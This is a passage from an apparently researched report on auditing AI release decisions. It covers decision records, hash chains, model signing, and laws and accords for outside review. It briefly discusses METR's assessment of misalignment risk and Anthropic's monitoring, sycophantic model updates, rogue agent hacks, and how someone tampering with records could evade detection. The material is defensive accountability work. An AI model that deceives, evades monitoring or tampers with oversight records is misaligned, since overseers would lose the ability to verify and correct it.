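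*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many described companies as reactive, acting after bad publicity or pressure from customers. Staff often did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and their companies' performance measures seldom rewarded it.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports similar problems, based on interviews with about 25 people who worked on ethics in technology companies. Launch schedules took priority, the benefits of ethics work were hard to quantify, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that staff relied on to learn about products. As a result, employees who raised a concern took a personal risk, especially if they came from a marginalised group. The finding about reorganisations fits the cases of closed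 and absorbed teams, where an ethics specialist could keep a job but lose the contacts that made it useful.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees, and found that even engineers with considerable influence often lacked the power to resolve them. Teaching engineers to recognise more problems would not help much unless someone with authority had to respond.

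These studies explain well why a review might fail, but none of them measured whether companies with stronger reviews released safer products. People who agree to an interview may be unusually frustrated or committed. All the interviews also took place before the cancellation of GPT-6.1, when frontier developers had much less experience with models that could break into other companies' systems.

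### Why the effect is hard to measure

Companies choose which of their reviewers' refusals to publish. Announcing a cancelled model can make a company look responsible, while reporting that executives overruled reviewers would invite lawsuits and bad press. Published cases therefore probably include too many successes and too few overrides.

Companies also choose when to publish. Axios reported that in mid-August 2026 Anthropic was insisting its safety measures were good enough to continue without slowing down. About two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had disclosed pausing training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. Anyone comparing the company with OpenAI in August would have thought that only OpenAI had paused.

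Review also has an effect when a product manager drops an idea because the board would probably reject it, but refusal counts miss these cases. A board that rejects nothing could therefore be very good at deterring bad proposals, or it could be approving everything without scrutiny. A high refusal rate is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that reviewers are strict or that product teams keep sending them bad ideas.

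Nobody appears to have compared similar AI companies with and without ethics boards whose decisions are binding. Such a comparison would be difficult because there are only a few frontier developers, and they differ in size, leadership, products and legal structure. A company that already cares about safety is also more likely to create a strong board, so its products might be safer even if the board did nothing.

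Research on banks has made more progress. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Banks that were already careful may have hired stronger risk managers, so this does not prove that the managers caused the difference. The researchers could make the comparison because banks publish their losses and disclose much about how they organise risk management.

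### What data would allow a test

An AI developer could make a similar comparison possible by publishing a few figures each year:

- the number of releases, and how many went to review
- how many the reviewers approved, approved with conditions, sent back or refused
- how many of those decisions someone overrode, and at what level
- how many releases the company later rolled back or restricted, separated by the reviewers' original decision

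The last figure is the most informative. If releases that went ahead over an objection later caused trouble much more often than other releases, the reviewers were probably identifying real problems. If both groups caused trouble equally often, the company would have reason to ask whether its reviewers were objecting to the right things. Microsoft already counts its Sensitive Use submissions, but readers can learn little from that count without the results.

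Recording each team's plan before the review begins, including the launch date, intended users and safeguards, would also let researchers compare it with what the company released. This comparison would capture conditions and delays, which refusal counts leave out. However, teams might learn to ask for more than they wanted so they could concede something, and the figures would still miss ideas that people abandoned before writing a plan.

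A company could learn more by randomly assigning lower-risk products to an advisory or a binding review and comparing how often serious problems followed. Suppose that 2% of releases cause a serious problem after an advisory review and 1% after a binding one. Researchers would need about 2,300 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Microsoft could finish such an experiment in about two years at its recent rate of nearly 2,500 reviews a year.

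OpenAI releases only a few frontier models a year and could never reach those numbers. Researchers studying models like Astra will have to work from individual cases, so they need to know what the reviewers recommended and who decided.

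## How to keep review records that an auditor can verify

An auditor who examines a release after the fact has to answer six questions:

1. Which version of the model did the reviewers examine?
2. What evidence did they have when they decided?
3. Who made the decision, and on what authority?
4. Did anyone object, and what conditions came with the decision?
5. Is the version in use the one they approved?
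6. Has anyone changed the records since?

Companies often have most of the information an auditor needs, but not in one place. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which version was live that day, its settings and who approved it. In many companies, staff would have to piece this together from experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and email threads.

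OpenAI has promised to keep records of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions. An auditor could use these records to answer some of the six questions, but OpenAI does not explain in its framework how anyone could detect later changes to the records. OpenAI lists an uneditable database among its possible safeguards, but only for recording what AI agents do.

### The decision record

A decision record is a written account of what reviewers examined, what they decided and on what conditions. Ojewale and colleagues propose that each record include the person responsible, the reasons, the exact model or deployment covered, any limits, and supporting documents such as test reports. An auditor also needs to see any objections and overrides, and the date the reviewers received the evidence.

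The example below is for the invented shop chatbot whose second candidate passed its harmful-answer test. The names and the shortened hashes are also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and request | Record 147, on review request 88 |
| Release candidate | Shop chatbot, manifest hash 3f9a…c27e |
| Intended use | Customers' questions for one chain of shops; the chatbot cannot issue refunds |
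| Evidence | Harmful-answer test on 10,000 fresh prompts: 6 harmful answers; upper end of the 95% interval 0.13%; limit 0.2%. Hash of the test code, prompts and results: b604…19ad |
| Date reviewers received it | 4 March 2026 |
| Earlier attempts | Candidate 81d0…44b9 failed the same test with 12 harmful answers (record 139) |
| Decision | Approval with conditions, 9 March 2026, by four votes to one |
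| Decision-makers | Ethics board: Adeyemi (chair), Haddad, Lindqvist, Moreau, Whitlock |
| Reasons | The harmful-answer rate is under the limit, and staff can switch the chatbot off within minutes |
| Dissent | Moreau: every test prompt was in English, but about a tenth of customers write in Spanish |
| Reply to the dissent | Adeyemi: the first stage is small, and the team will test Spanish before expanding it |
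| Conditions | No more than 5% of customers; a Spanish test before any increase; approval expires on 9 June 2026 |
| Override | None |
| Signatures | All five board members and the model owner |

The entry on earlier attempts matters because a team that keeps submitting slightly different candidate models will eventually have one pass by luck. An auditor who saw only the successful test would not know how many had failed.

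The records also need to cover refusals and decisions that no review is necessary. Ojewale and colleagues include a "risk waiver", which records permission to depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. With records like these, OpenAI's directors could have looked up which GPT-4 enhancements the Deployment Safety Board had approved.

### An internal audit in five stages

A decision record summarises evidence that someone has to produce first. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a way to produce that evidence before launch. A company's own audit team works through five stages with the people building the product, and each stage produces documents.

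| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for, which principles apply and whom it could harm | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built each part and how the parts fit together; begin a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved; system overview; interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development documents and look for gaps | Checklist; model cards, which describe a model's performance and limits; datasheets, which describe its data |
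| Testing | Try to make the product fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results; chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and decide what has to change | Plan for reducing the risks; design history file; summary report |

US law requires makers of many medical devices to keep a design history file, which shows that they followed the required design process. Raji and colleagues adapt the idea to algorithms, so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions made during development.

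"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" illustrates its audit process with an invented smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth. At the scoping stage, the worst outcome seems to be a few annoyed customers. During mapping, the auditors identify people who may not smile in the expected way, including some autistic people and people from cultures with different habits in photographs. The datasheet for the training photographs shows that nearly 78% of the people pictured are 45 or younger. After testing, the auditors find that the detector works less well for some groups. The company could retrain it on more varied photographs or let customers choose whether to use the automatic trigger.

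The other hypothetical product is a tool for predicting child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child in danger. Here the audit might lead the company to cancel the project.

Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and they warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. They leave open how a company should choose which products to audit. They describe the work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", so a company that ships thousands of features a year could not do all of it for each one, but they allow for a lighter version.

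When auditors find that a document they need does not exist, they may write it themselves or ask the product team to write it. This is better than leaving a gap, but a risk assessment written after launch is much weaker evidence of what people knew before it, so the file has to show when each document was written.

### What later work has added

Model cards and datasheets describe a system at one moment, and people usually compile them by hand. Ojewale and colleagues propose a log to which software adds an entry for every training run, evaluation and deployment, and people add approvals, waivers and attestations. Every entry carries the same identifiers for the model and the deployment, so an auditor can put the entries in order and check whether approval came before launch. For high-risk systems, the log's rules could require an approval before any entry for a completed deployment.

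They also wrote a small open-source library that does this. A developer can attach it to a common training program with a few lines of code, and a compliance officer can record an approval without touching the model's code. They demonstrated the library on example components, not in a working company, so the overhead of using it on millions of daily events is unknown.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) do not consider internal auditors independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. They want outside auditors to read release checklists, records of escalated concerns and decision records, and then interview staff about what happens in practice. They also suggest using statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to check that the deployed model is the one that was audited. This would help an auditor who can query a live service but cannot inspect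 the model files on its servers.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A release gate already uses a hash to identify the approved model. For an audit, the company also has to hash the evaluation code, the test prompts, the grading instructions, the pass mark and the raw results. Otherwise someone could replace difficult questions with easier ones and report the new score under the old test's name.

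For large models, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends hashing each file separately, which computers can do in parallel, and dividing extremely large files into portions. Someone who uses only some of the files can then check those without processing the rest.

A hash identifies a file but not the person who vouches for it. A digital signature adds that information:

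1. The signer holds a private key, which stays secret, and gives out a matching public key.
2. Software hashes the record and uses the private key to compute a signature from the result.
3. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the record and the key. If someone changes even the date, the check fails.

An attestation is a signed statement that a named party did a named check on a named model version. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes claims about a model's integrity (it has this hash), its provenance (it came from this process and these inputs) and its properties (it got this score on this test). Most of a review team's findings are claims about properties.

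A digital signature on a review record shows who made a claim, but not whether the claim is true. A laboratory can validly sign a false test result, but it can't easily deny having made the claim, and anyone who discovers the falsehood has a reason to distrust its other attestations. Each reviewer also has to control their own key, because administrators who can use everyone's keys can approve a model in a reviewer's name.

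A trusted timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time. The company sends the file's hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. The service never sees the file. An auditor can use the timestamp to confirm that the minutes of a meeting were not written after that time, but not to confirm when the meeting took place.

Timestamps are especially useful for pass marks. A timestamp on the safety standard for GPT-6.1 Astra could have shown whether OpenAI set the standard before seeing the results. But a company could timestamp several standards and reveal only the convenient one, so each standard also needs a numbered entry in a log.

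### How a hash chain exposes a changed date

A signature protects the contents of a record, but someone could still remove the whole record. A hash chain makes this harder by linking each record to all the earlier ones:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || r(i))

Here r(i) is the new record, h(i−1) is the previous hash, || joins the two, and H is the hash function. The first record has no previous hash, so the chain begins with an agreed starting value. Ojewale and colleagues use "GENESIS" as this value and SHA-256 as the hash function.

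A much simpler function shows how the chain works. It starts with a hash of 1. For each record, it multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the day of the month, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The board approved the shop chatbot on 9 March. Suppose customers had been using it since 6 March, and a manager later changes the approval date to 5 March to hide this.

| Record | Day in March | Original hash | Hash after the change |
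|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Board approval | 9, changed to 5 | 52 | 48 |
| First monitoring report | 16 | 51 | 11 |

For the original approval, 14 × 10 + 9 = 149, and dividing by 97 leaves a remainder of 52. With the false date, 14 × 10 + 5 = 145, which leaves 48. If the manager changes only the date, an auditor who recalculates the chain gets 48 where the log has 52. The checking program in the library by Ojewale and colleagues recalculates the chain automatically and reports the position of the first mismatch.

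A more careful manager would also replace the later hashes. The log would then end in 11, and the auditor would find no errors in the calculations. But if the company had sent the auditor the latest hash, 51, on 16 March, the auditor could see that the log had changed. Someone outside the company therefore has to hold the latest hash.

The hash in this example has only 97 possible values, so a forger could adjust other details until the chain ended in 51 again. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, and nobody knows a practical way to find a false record with the same hash as the true one. The manager would also need the board members' keys to sign the record with its new date.

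The outside copy protects only the records that existed when the company sent it. If the company sends a hash every Friday, someone can rewrite Tuesday's record on Wednesday without leaving a trace in the chain. Someone could also delete the newest records, since the shorter chain is still consistent. Ojewale and colleagues present outside anchoring as a way to strengthen a log, but an auditor who does not trust the company's administrators needs it.

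An auditor, a regulator or a public log could hold the hash of each review record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain to anchor logs of AI agents' actions. A company that makes only a few release decisions a month could instead email each hash to two outside organisations. Both would have to collude with the company to hide a change to the record.

### Finding one record among many

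A hash chain is awkward when an auditor wants to check a single old record. The auditor has to recalculate every later step, so the company has to hand over all the later records as well. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs:

1. The company hashes each of its 1,024 records.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512.
3. It repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. Going from 1,024 to 1 takes ten rounds.

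The company gives the root to an outside holder. To prove later that a record belongs to the set, the company shows the auditor the record and the ten hashes it was paired with, one from each round. The auditor combines them in order and compares the result with the root. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 320 bytes long. A set of about a million records would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

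The auditor does not see the other 1,023 records. But an outsider could work out a very short record from its hash by trying likely contents, such as "approved" or "refused". The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it and revealing that number only to people allowed to read the record.

### Standards for signing models and recording how they were built

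By 2026, companies could use several existing open standards for parts of this record-keeping, though these were designed mainly to stop attackers from tampering with software on its way to users.

In-toto is a general format for attestations, in which each statement identifies a file by its hash and makes a claim about it. The developer ralphbean points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that model signatures, accounts of how a model was built and lists of its components can all take this form. A company could also record its review decisions in this format, and a release gate could read them.

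SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification whose *Build* requirements have three levels above zero. At level 1 the producer supplies an account of how the software was built, at level 2 a hosted build service signs that account, and at level 3 the service has stronger protection against tampering. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a separate set of levels for how organisations write, review and manage source code (SLSA, 2025). A further set, for detecting tampering with the computers that build the software, was still in draft in May 2026.

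A company can use SLSA internally to make sure that the code it runs is the code its staff tested and reviewed. SLSA does not assess the quality of the code, and it does not protect against a producer of closed software who acts in bad faith. The second limit is serious for an auditor, who must consider that the company itself may be hiding something.

The most directly relevant standard is the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)'s model-signing specification. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a single signature file that covers a model's parameters, its settings and related files such as datasets. They planned to add details such as the sources of training data and the hardware used. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable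 Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the foundation has also integrated the standard into Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. The tools are still young, though, and the October 2025 version of the signing program, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), is labelled "Alpha".

NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it. This protects customers, but it does not show that the published model is the one that reviewers examined weeks earlier. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as early as possible and again at publication, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. For a review, the important time to sign is when engineers freeze the release candidate.

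Sigstore, an open-source signing service, also helps with stolen or misused keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how it issues a certificate tied to a person or a training system, valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature then goes into a transparency log, which people can add entries to but not remove them from. Colleagues who watch the log can notice if an insider secretly signs a model in the company's name. As *model transparency go* explains, users can check with an inclusion proof that a model's signature is in the log.

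A public log could reveal that a company has an unreleased model. The standard allows private logs for this reason, but the company controls a private log itself, so it still needs someone outside to hold the latest hash.

These standards cover model files and build steps much better than human decisions. SLSA and the model-signing standard have no ready-made format for recording an ethics board's approval, its conditions or a member's dissent. They also don't cover the model's outputs. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, Sharif proposes a chain of signed attestations from training data to each output, and notes that no production system yet signs outputs this way. The draft is one person's proposal and has not been adopted as a standard.

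### What a sound log leaves unproven

If a company logs a bad test perfectly, an auditor can be sure only that nobody has changed the record. For GPT-4o, a flawless log would have contained favourable user ratings and no measurement of sycophancy.

Auditors can partly check the quality of the evidence by rerunning some of the evaluations. Brundage and colleagues recommend this to find out whether the company carried out its tests as described, and they expect it to catch some selective reporting of favourable results. If a company has logged 200 evaluations and misreported 10, an auditor who reruns 30 at random has about an 81% chance of including at least one of the misreported ones. If only one is misreported, the chance is 15%. The auditor should choose the sample after the company has handed over the log's latest hash, so that nobody can alter the chosen records first.

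A rerun will rarely reproduce every answer, because chatbots' answers are usually generated partly at random. The auditor therefore has to check whether the difference between the original score and the new one is larger than chance would explain. A rerun can confirm that staff reported a test honestly, but not that the test measured the right thing. To check that, the auditor needs the freedom to design new tests.

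Establishing that reviewers read the evidence is even harder. If software records that a member had a 90-page report open for four minutes, the member probably did not read it, but an hour with the file open proves little. It helps to ask questions that require some knowledge of the report. For example, a board could ask each member to write down the weakest piece of evidence before the meeting. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no checklists for a similar reason, and suggest asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk.

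An auditor can also follow up on recorded dissent. If Moreau objected that the chatbot had no Spanish test, the auditor can check whether the company ran one before expanding the service. Members should be able to add their objections to the log themselves, because a chair who writes the only summary may omit or soften them. A long run of unanimous approvals gives the auditor a good reason to interview the members privately, though it doesn't prove there is a problem.

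Finally, someone may never log a decision. A hash chain doesn't protect against this, because there is no record to alter. Companies can reduce the risk by numbering every review request when a team opens it. If requests 85 and 87 are in the log but 86 is missing, the auditor can ask what happened to it. The auditor can also take the hash of every model in the deployment logs and look for a matching approval. A model without one points to a bypassed review, a missing record or an emergency release that nobody followed up.

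This comparison works only if the deployment logs are complete, because a team that runs a model on unlisted servers could escape both checks. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, which means tracking a company's use of computing power to find large undisclosed training runs or deployments. They consider this technically difficult, and it would probably miss small jobs. They also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, who may know about a decision that no computer system recorded.

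### Objections to keeping such records

Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets. The evaluation record for a frontier model can reveal how the company trained the model, what the company plans to release and where the model's safeguards are weak, and the auditor may also work for a competitor. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its published results to protect intellectual property.

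A company can limit this risk by sharing a signed reference to a record, with only a few harmless details, and keeping the rest on its own systems. If it builds a Merkle tree from the fields of a decision record, it can black out one field and still prove that the others are genuine. For deeper checks, Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which a "clean team" examines confidential information in an isolated environment and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. They also describe tests by the non-profit OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. These tests used protected areas of computer chips so that the company and the evaluator could each keep their material secret, but they have so far covered only small systems outside normal production.

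Lawyers may advise against writing objections down, because opponents can use them in court. In the United States, legal privilege protects confidential requests for legal advice and the answers, but it does not cover a fact merely because someone also told it to a lawyer. Showing a privileged memo to an outside auditor may end the protection. Boards can handle this by keeping legal advice in a separate document and logging only that a lawyer gave advice, on which question and when. Test results, votes and conditions stay in the decision record.

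This does not fully answer the objection, since a signed warning from an engineer would be very useful to someone suing the company. But a company that approved a release for good reasons also benefits from being able to prove what those reasons were.

Some records contain dangerous information. The results of a biology test might help someone make a weapon, and a cybersecurity test might contain a working attack on software that millions of people use. For these records, the log can hold just the hash, while the contents stay in a restricted store. A biologist with the right clearance can check one part and a security specialist another. If keeping the material is too risky, staff can destroy it and leave the hash in the log. The log remains consistent, but nobody can check the contents again, so an independent expert should examine them and sign an attestation before staff destroy them.

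The hardest objection to answer is that audits may change what reviewers write. People who know that an auditor will read their words may hedge every sentence, add warnings to protect themselves, or voice their real doubts only in unrecorded conversations. Employers can also use detailed logs to monitor employees, a danger that Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge.

A company can lessen the problem by recording conclusions, reasons and dissent but not the whole discussion. Reviewers can think aloud, change their minds and ask naive questions without leaving a transcript. The company also has to protect people whose objections turn out to be wrong, since otherwise the safest course is to write nothing. Nobody has yet measured how much these precautions help. Ojewale and colleagues suggest field experiments to test whether expecting an audit changes how people behave.

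## Who checks the records from outside the company

An outside organisation that holds the latest hash of a company's log can tell whether someone has altered the log, but the hash gives it no right to read the records. That right has to come from a law, a contract or the company's consent. Existing laws mostly entitle governments to reports and summaries. Outsiders who see the underlying evidence are usually evaluators the company has invited.

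### California's act

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (*Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) places its main duties on companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving a weapon, an unsupervised attack or crime, or a loss of control.

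The framework has to cover ten subjects, and two of them concern release reviews. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also describe the governance practices that make sure these reviews happen. The act does not require a review body, so an ethics board, a single executive or an ordinary management meeting would each satisfy it. It also does not give reviewers any power over a release.

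The act requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes, which can make a voluntary promise enforceable. If a company promises that a committee will review every frontier model and then skips a review, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is hard to violate. The penalty may also not deter a company that is determined to launch, because $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to have these duties.

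The public receives a transparency report when the company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report summarises the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The company may redact the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and confidential accounts of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

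None of these documents is a decision record. The act does not give an auditor the right to inspect votes or objections, and a company does not have to use outside evaluators unless it commits to them in its own framework. The computing-power threshold could also become a poor guide to which models are dangerous, because more efficient training could produce a very capable model below it. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

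### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed and Meta refused, but companies that refuse still have the duties in the act.

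Under the code's safety chapter, a company should assign responsibility for systemic risk at several levels. A committee of the directors, or another suitable independent body such as a council, oversees the risk. Executives manage it, other staff monitor it, and an internal audit function or its equivalent checks whether the whole process works. An AI ethics board could fill the oversight role. The code comes closer than California's act to requiring an internal review body, but it neither requires that body to examine each release nor gives it a veto. The company itself commits to going ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable.

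The company explains that determination in a model report, which it sends to the European Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version. It must keep the supporting documentation for at least ten years. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the company searched early and found no one qualified.

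Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not approve models before launch, but it can act against a release without the company's agreement. No auditor or California official can do this under California's act.

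### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law drops that prohibition and largely follows California's approach, in which large developers publish a framework and describe their governance. It does not require an ethics board or give one any power over a release.

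New York goes further than California in some respects. Companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies' internal controls, but not testing AI models.

### What OpenAI publishes in response

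OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public response to the Californian and European rules. It is the framework California requires, but for the EU it is only a summary of a longer document, so the AI Office may know more than the public about how the company makes decisions.

OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that reasoning. An auditor can later check whether any of those conditions occurred and whether anyone reopened the decision. The assessment results go into a model report, and the company publishes details in a system card or similar document.

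In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it "may solicit and obtain" input from external experts, who might test safeguards or advise the Safety Advisory Group. Its commitments under the EU code of practice are firmer. OpenAI cites outside audits and ISO 27001 certification for its information security programme, but the framework does not commit it to an outside audit of release decisions.

OpenAI assesses at least once a year whether the framework is still adequate. If it finds that it has not followed the EU code, it will draft and carry out a plan to correct this. It does not promise to publish the assessment or the plan. Readers can therefore learn the procedure but have little way of telling whether the company followed it for a particular model.

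### The White House commitments

Six companies have made a broader promise about outside auditors to the US government. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
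- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor

The last layer could help with misreporting. OpenAI's directors once had to rely on the chief executive's account of what a safety board had approved. A committee that hears directly from an auditor has a second source. But the accord does not give the auditor or the committee any power to stop a release.

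The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes their commitment to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027. Each company will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by that date to review its compliance.

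The commitments cover six companies, not including Microsoft. They remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before the auditor had read any records. Anthropic and OpenAI had already invited outside evaluators, so the deadline may require little of them, but it could matter more at a company with no such arrangement.

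President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," which is a fair description of the enforcement. Still, the promise is public and has a date, so journalists and investors can ask in January whether companies have kept it. A company that falsely told investors it had complied could face legal trouble under existing securities law.

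### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) in autumn 2026. The report covers several kinds of danger and has a full internal version and a redacted public one.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They could assess Anthropic's argument but could not search the company's records for evidence against it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

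The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version gave them a less favourable view of its monitoring than the public evidence alone would have.

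If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do much damage, the same argument will not support releasing a more capable successor. An executive who read only that METR agreed the risk was low could easily miss this.

The November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more evidence. It was part of an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the company gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, and it thought the August report had understated the speedup.

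Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. A companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence might increase the risk METR was assessing. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement where they would most want to check it.

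On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about July. The timing suggests that outside review may have had some influence, but the company was also preparing to sell shares and had its own reasons to disclose risks carefully.

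The two reviews are good evidence that outsiders can reach conclusions a company did not reach itself. They are weak evidence about release gates, because both assess risk in models that Anthropic had already built and was using, and METR had no vote in either review on whether to deploy a model.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Certification works differently from METR's reviews. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation must assess risks and impacts, audit itself, hold management reviews and correct failures. An accredited certification body examines its documents, interviews staff and samples records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

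Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. OpenAI describes its own approach as informed by the standard, which is a weaker claim.

A certification auditor checks whether the organisation has a suitable procedure and follows it. The auditor may look at one release as a sample, but the certificate does not mean that this release was safe or that later ones will be. For example, if a company's procedure lets the chief executive overrule reviewers as long as someone records the reasons, an override recorded with poor reasons still conforms. The sycophantic GPT-4o update might have passed such an audit, since OpenAI had followed its own rules.

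Certification can still catch some important failures. If a company has promised to review every high-risk product, an auditor who samples twenty might find six without a review, which a close study of one model could miss. Certification is also more practical for a small supplier, which METR is unlikely to examine.

| Instrument | Does it require an internal review body? | Does it give reviewers power over release? | What do outsiders receive? |
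|---|---|---|---|
| California's act | No; the company describes its governance | No | Public reports; confidential summaries and incident reports for the state |
| EU code | It requires a committee or similar body to oversee risk, but not to review each release | No, though the company must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable | Model reports for the AI Office; the Commission can demand more |
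| New York's act (from January 2027) | No; the company describes its governance | No | A public framework; incident reports for the state |
| White House accord (voluntary) | An internal team and a board committee | No | Access for an external auditor, on terms the accord leaves open |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Defined roles, internal audits and management reviews | No | A certificate; the auditor sees sampled records |

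### Who pays, who selects and who may publish

An outside auditor can depend on a company almost as much as the company's own staff do. If the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, the auditor may lose the client by writing a harsh report.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India, with industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

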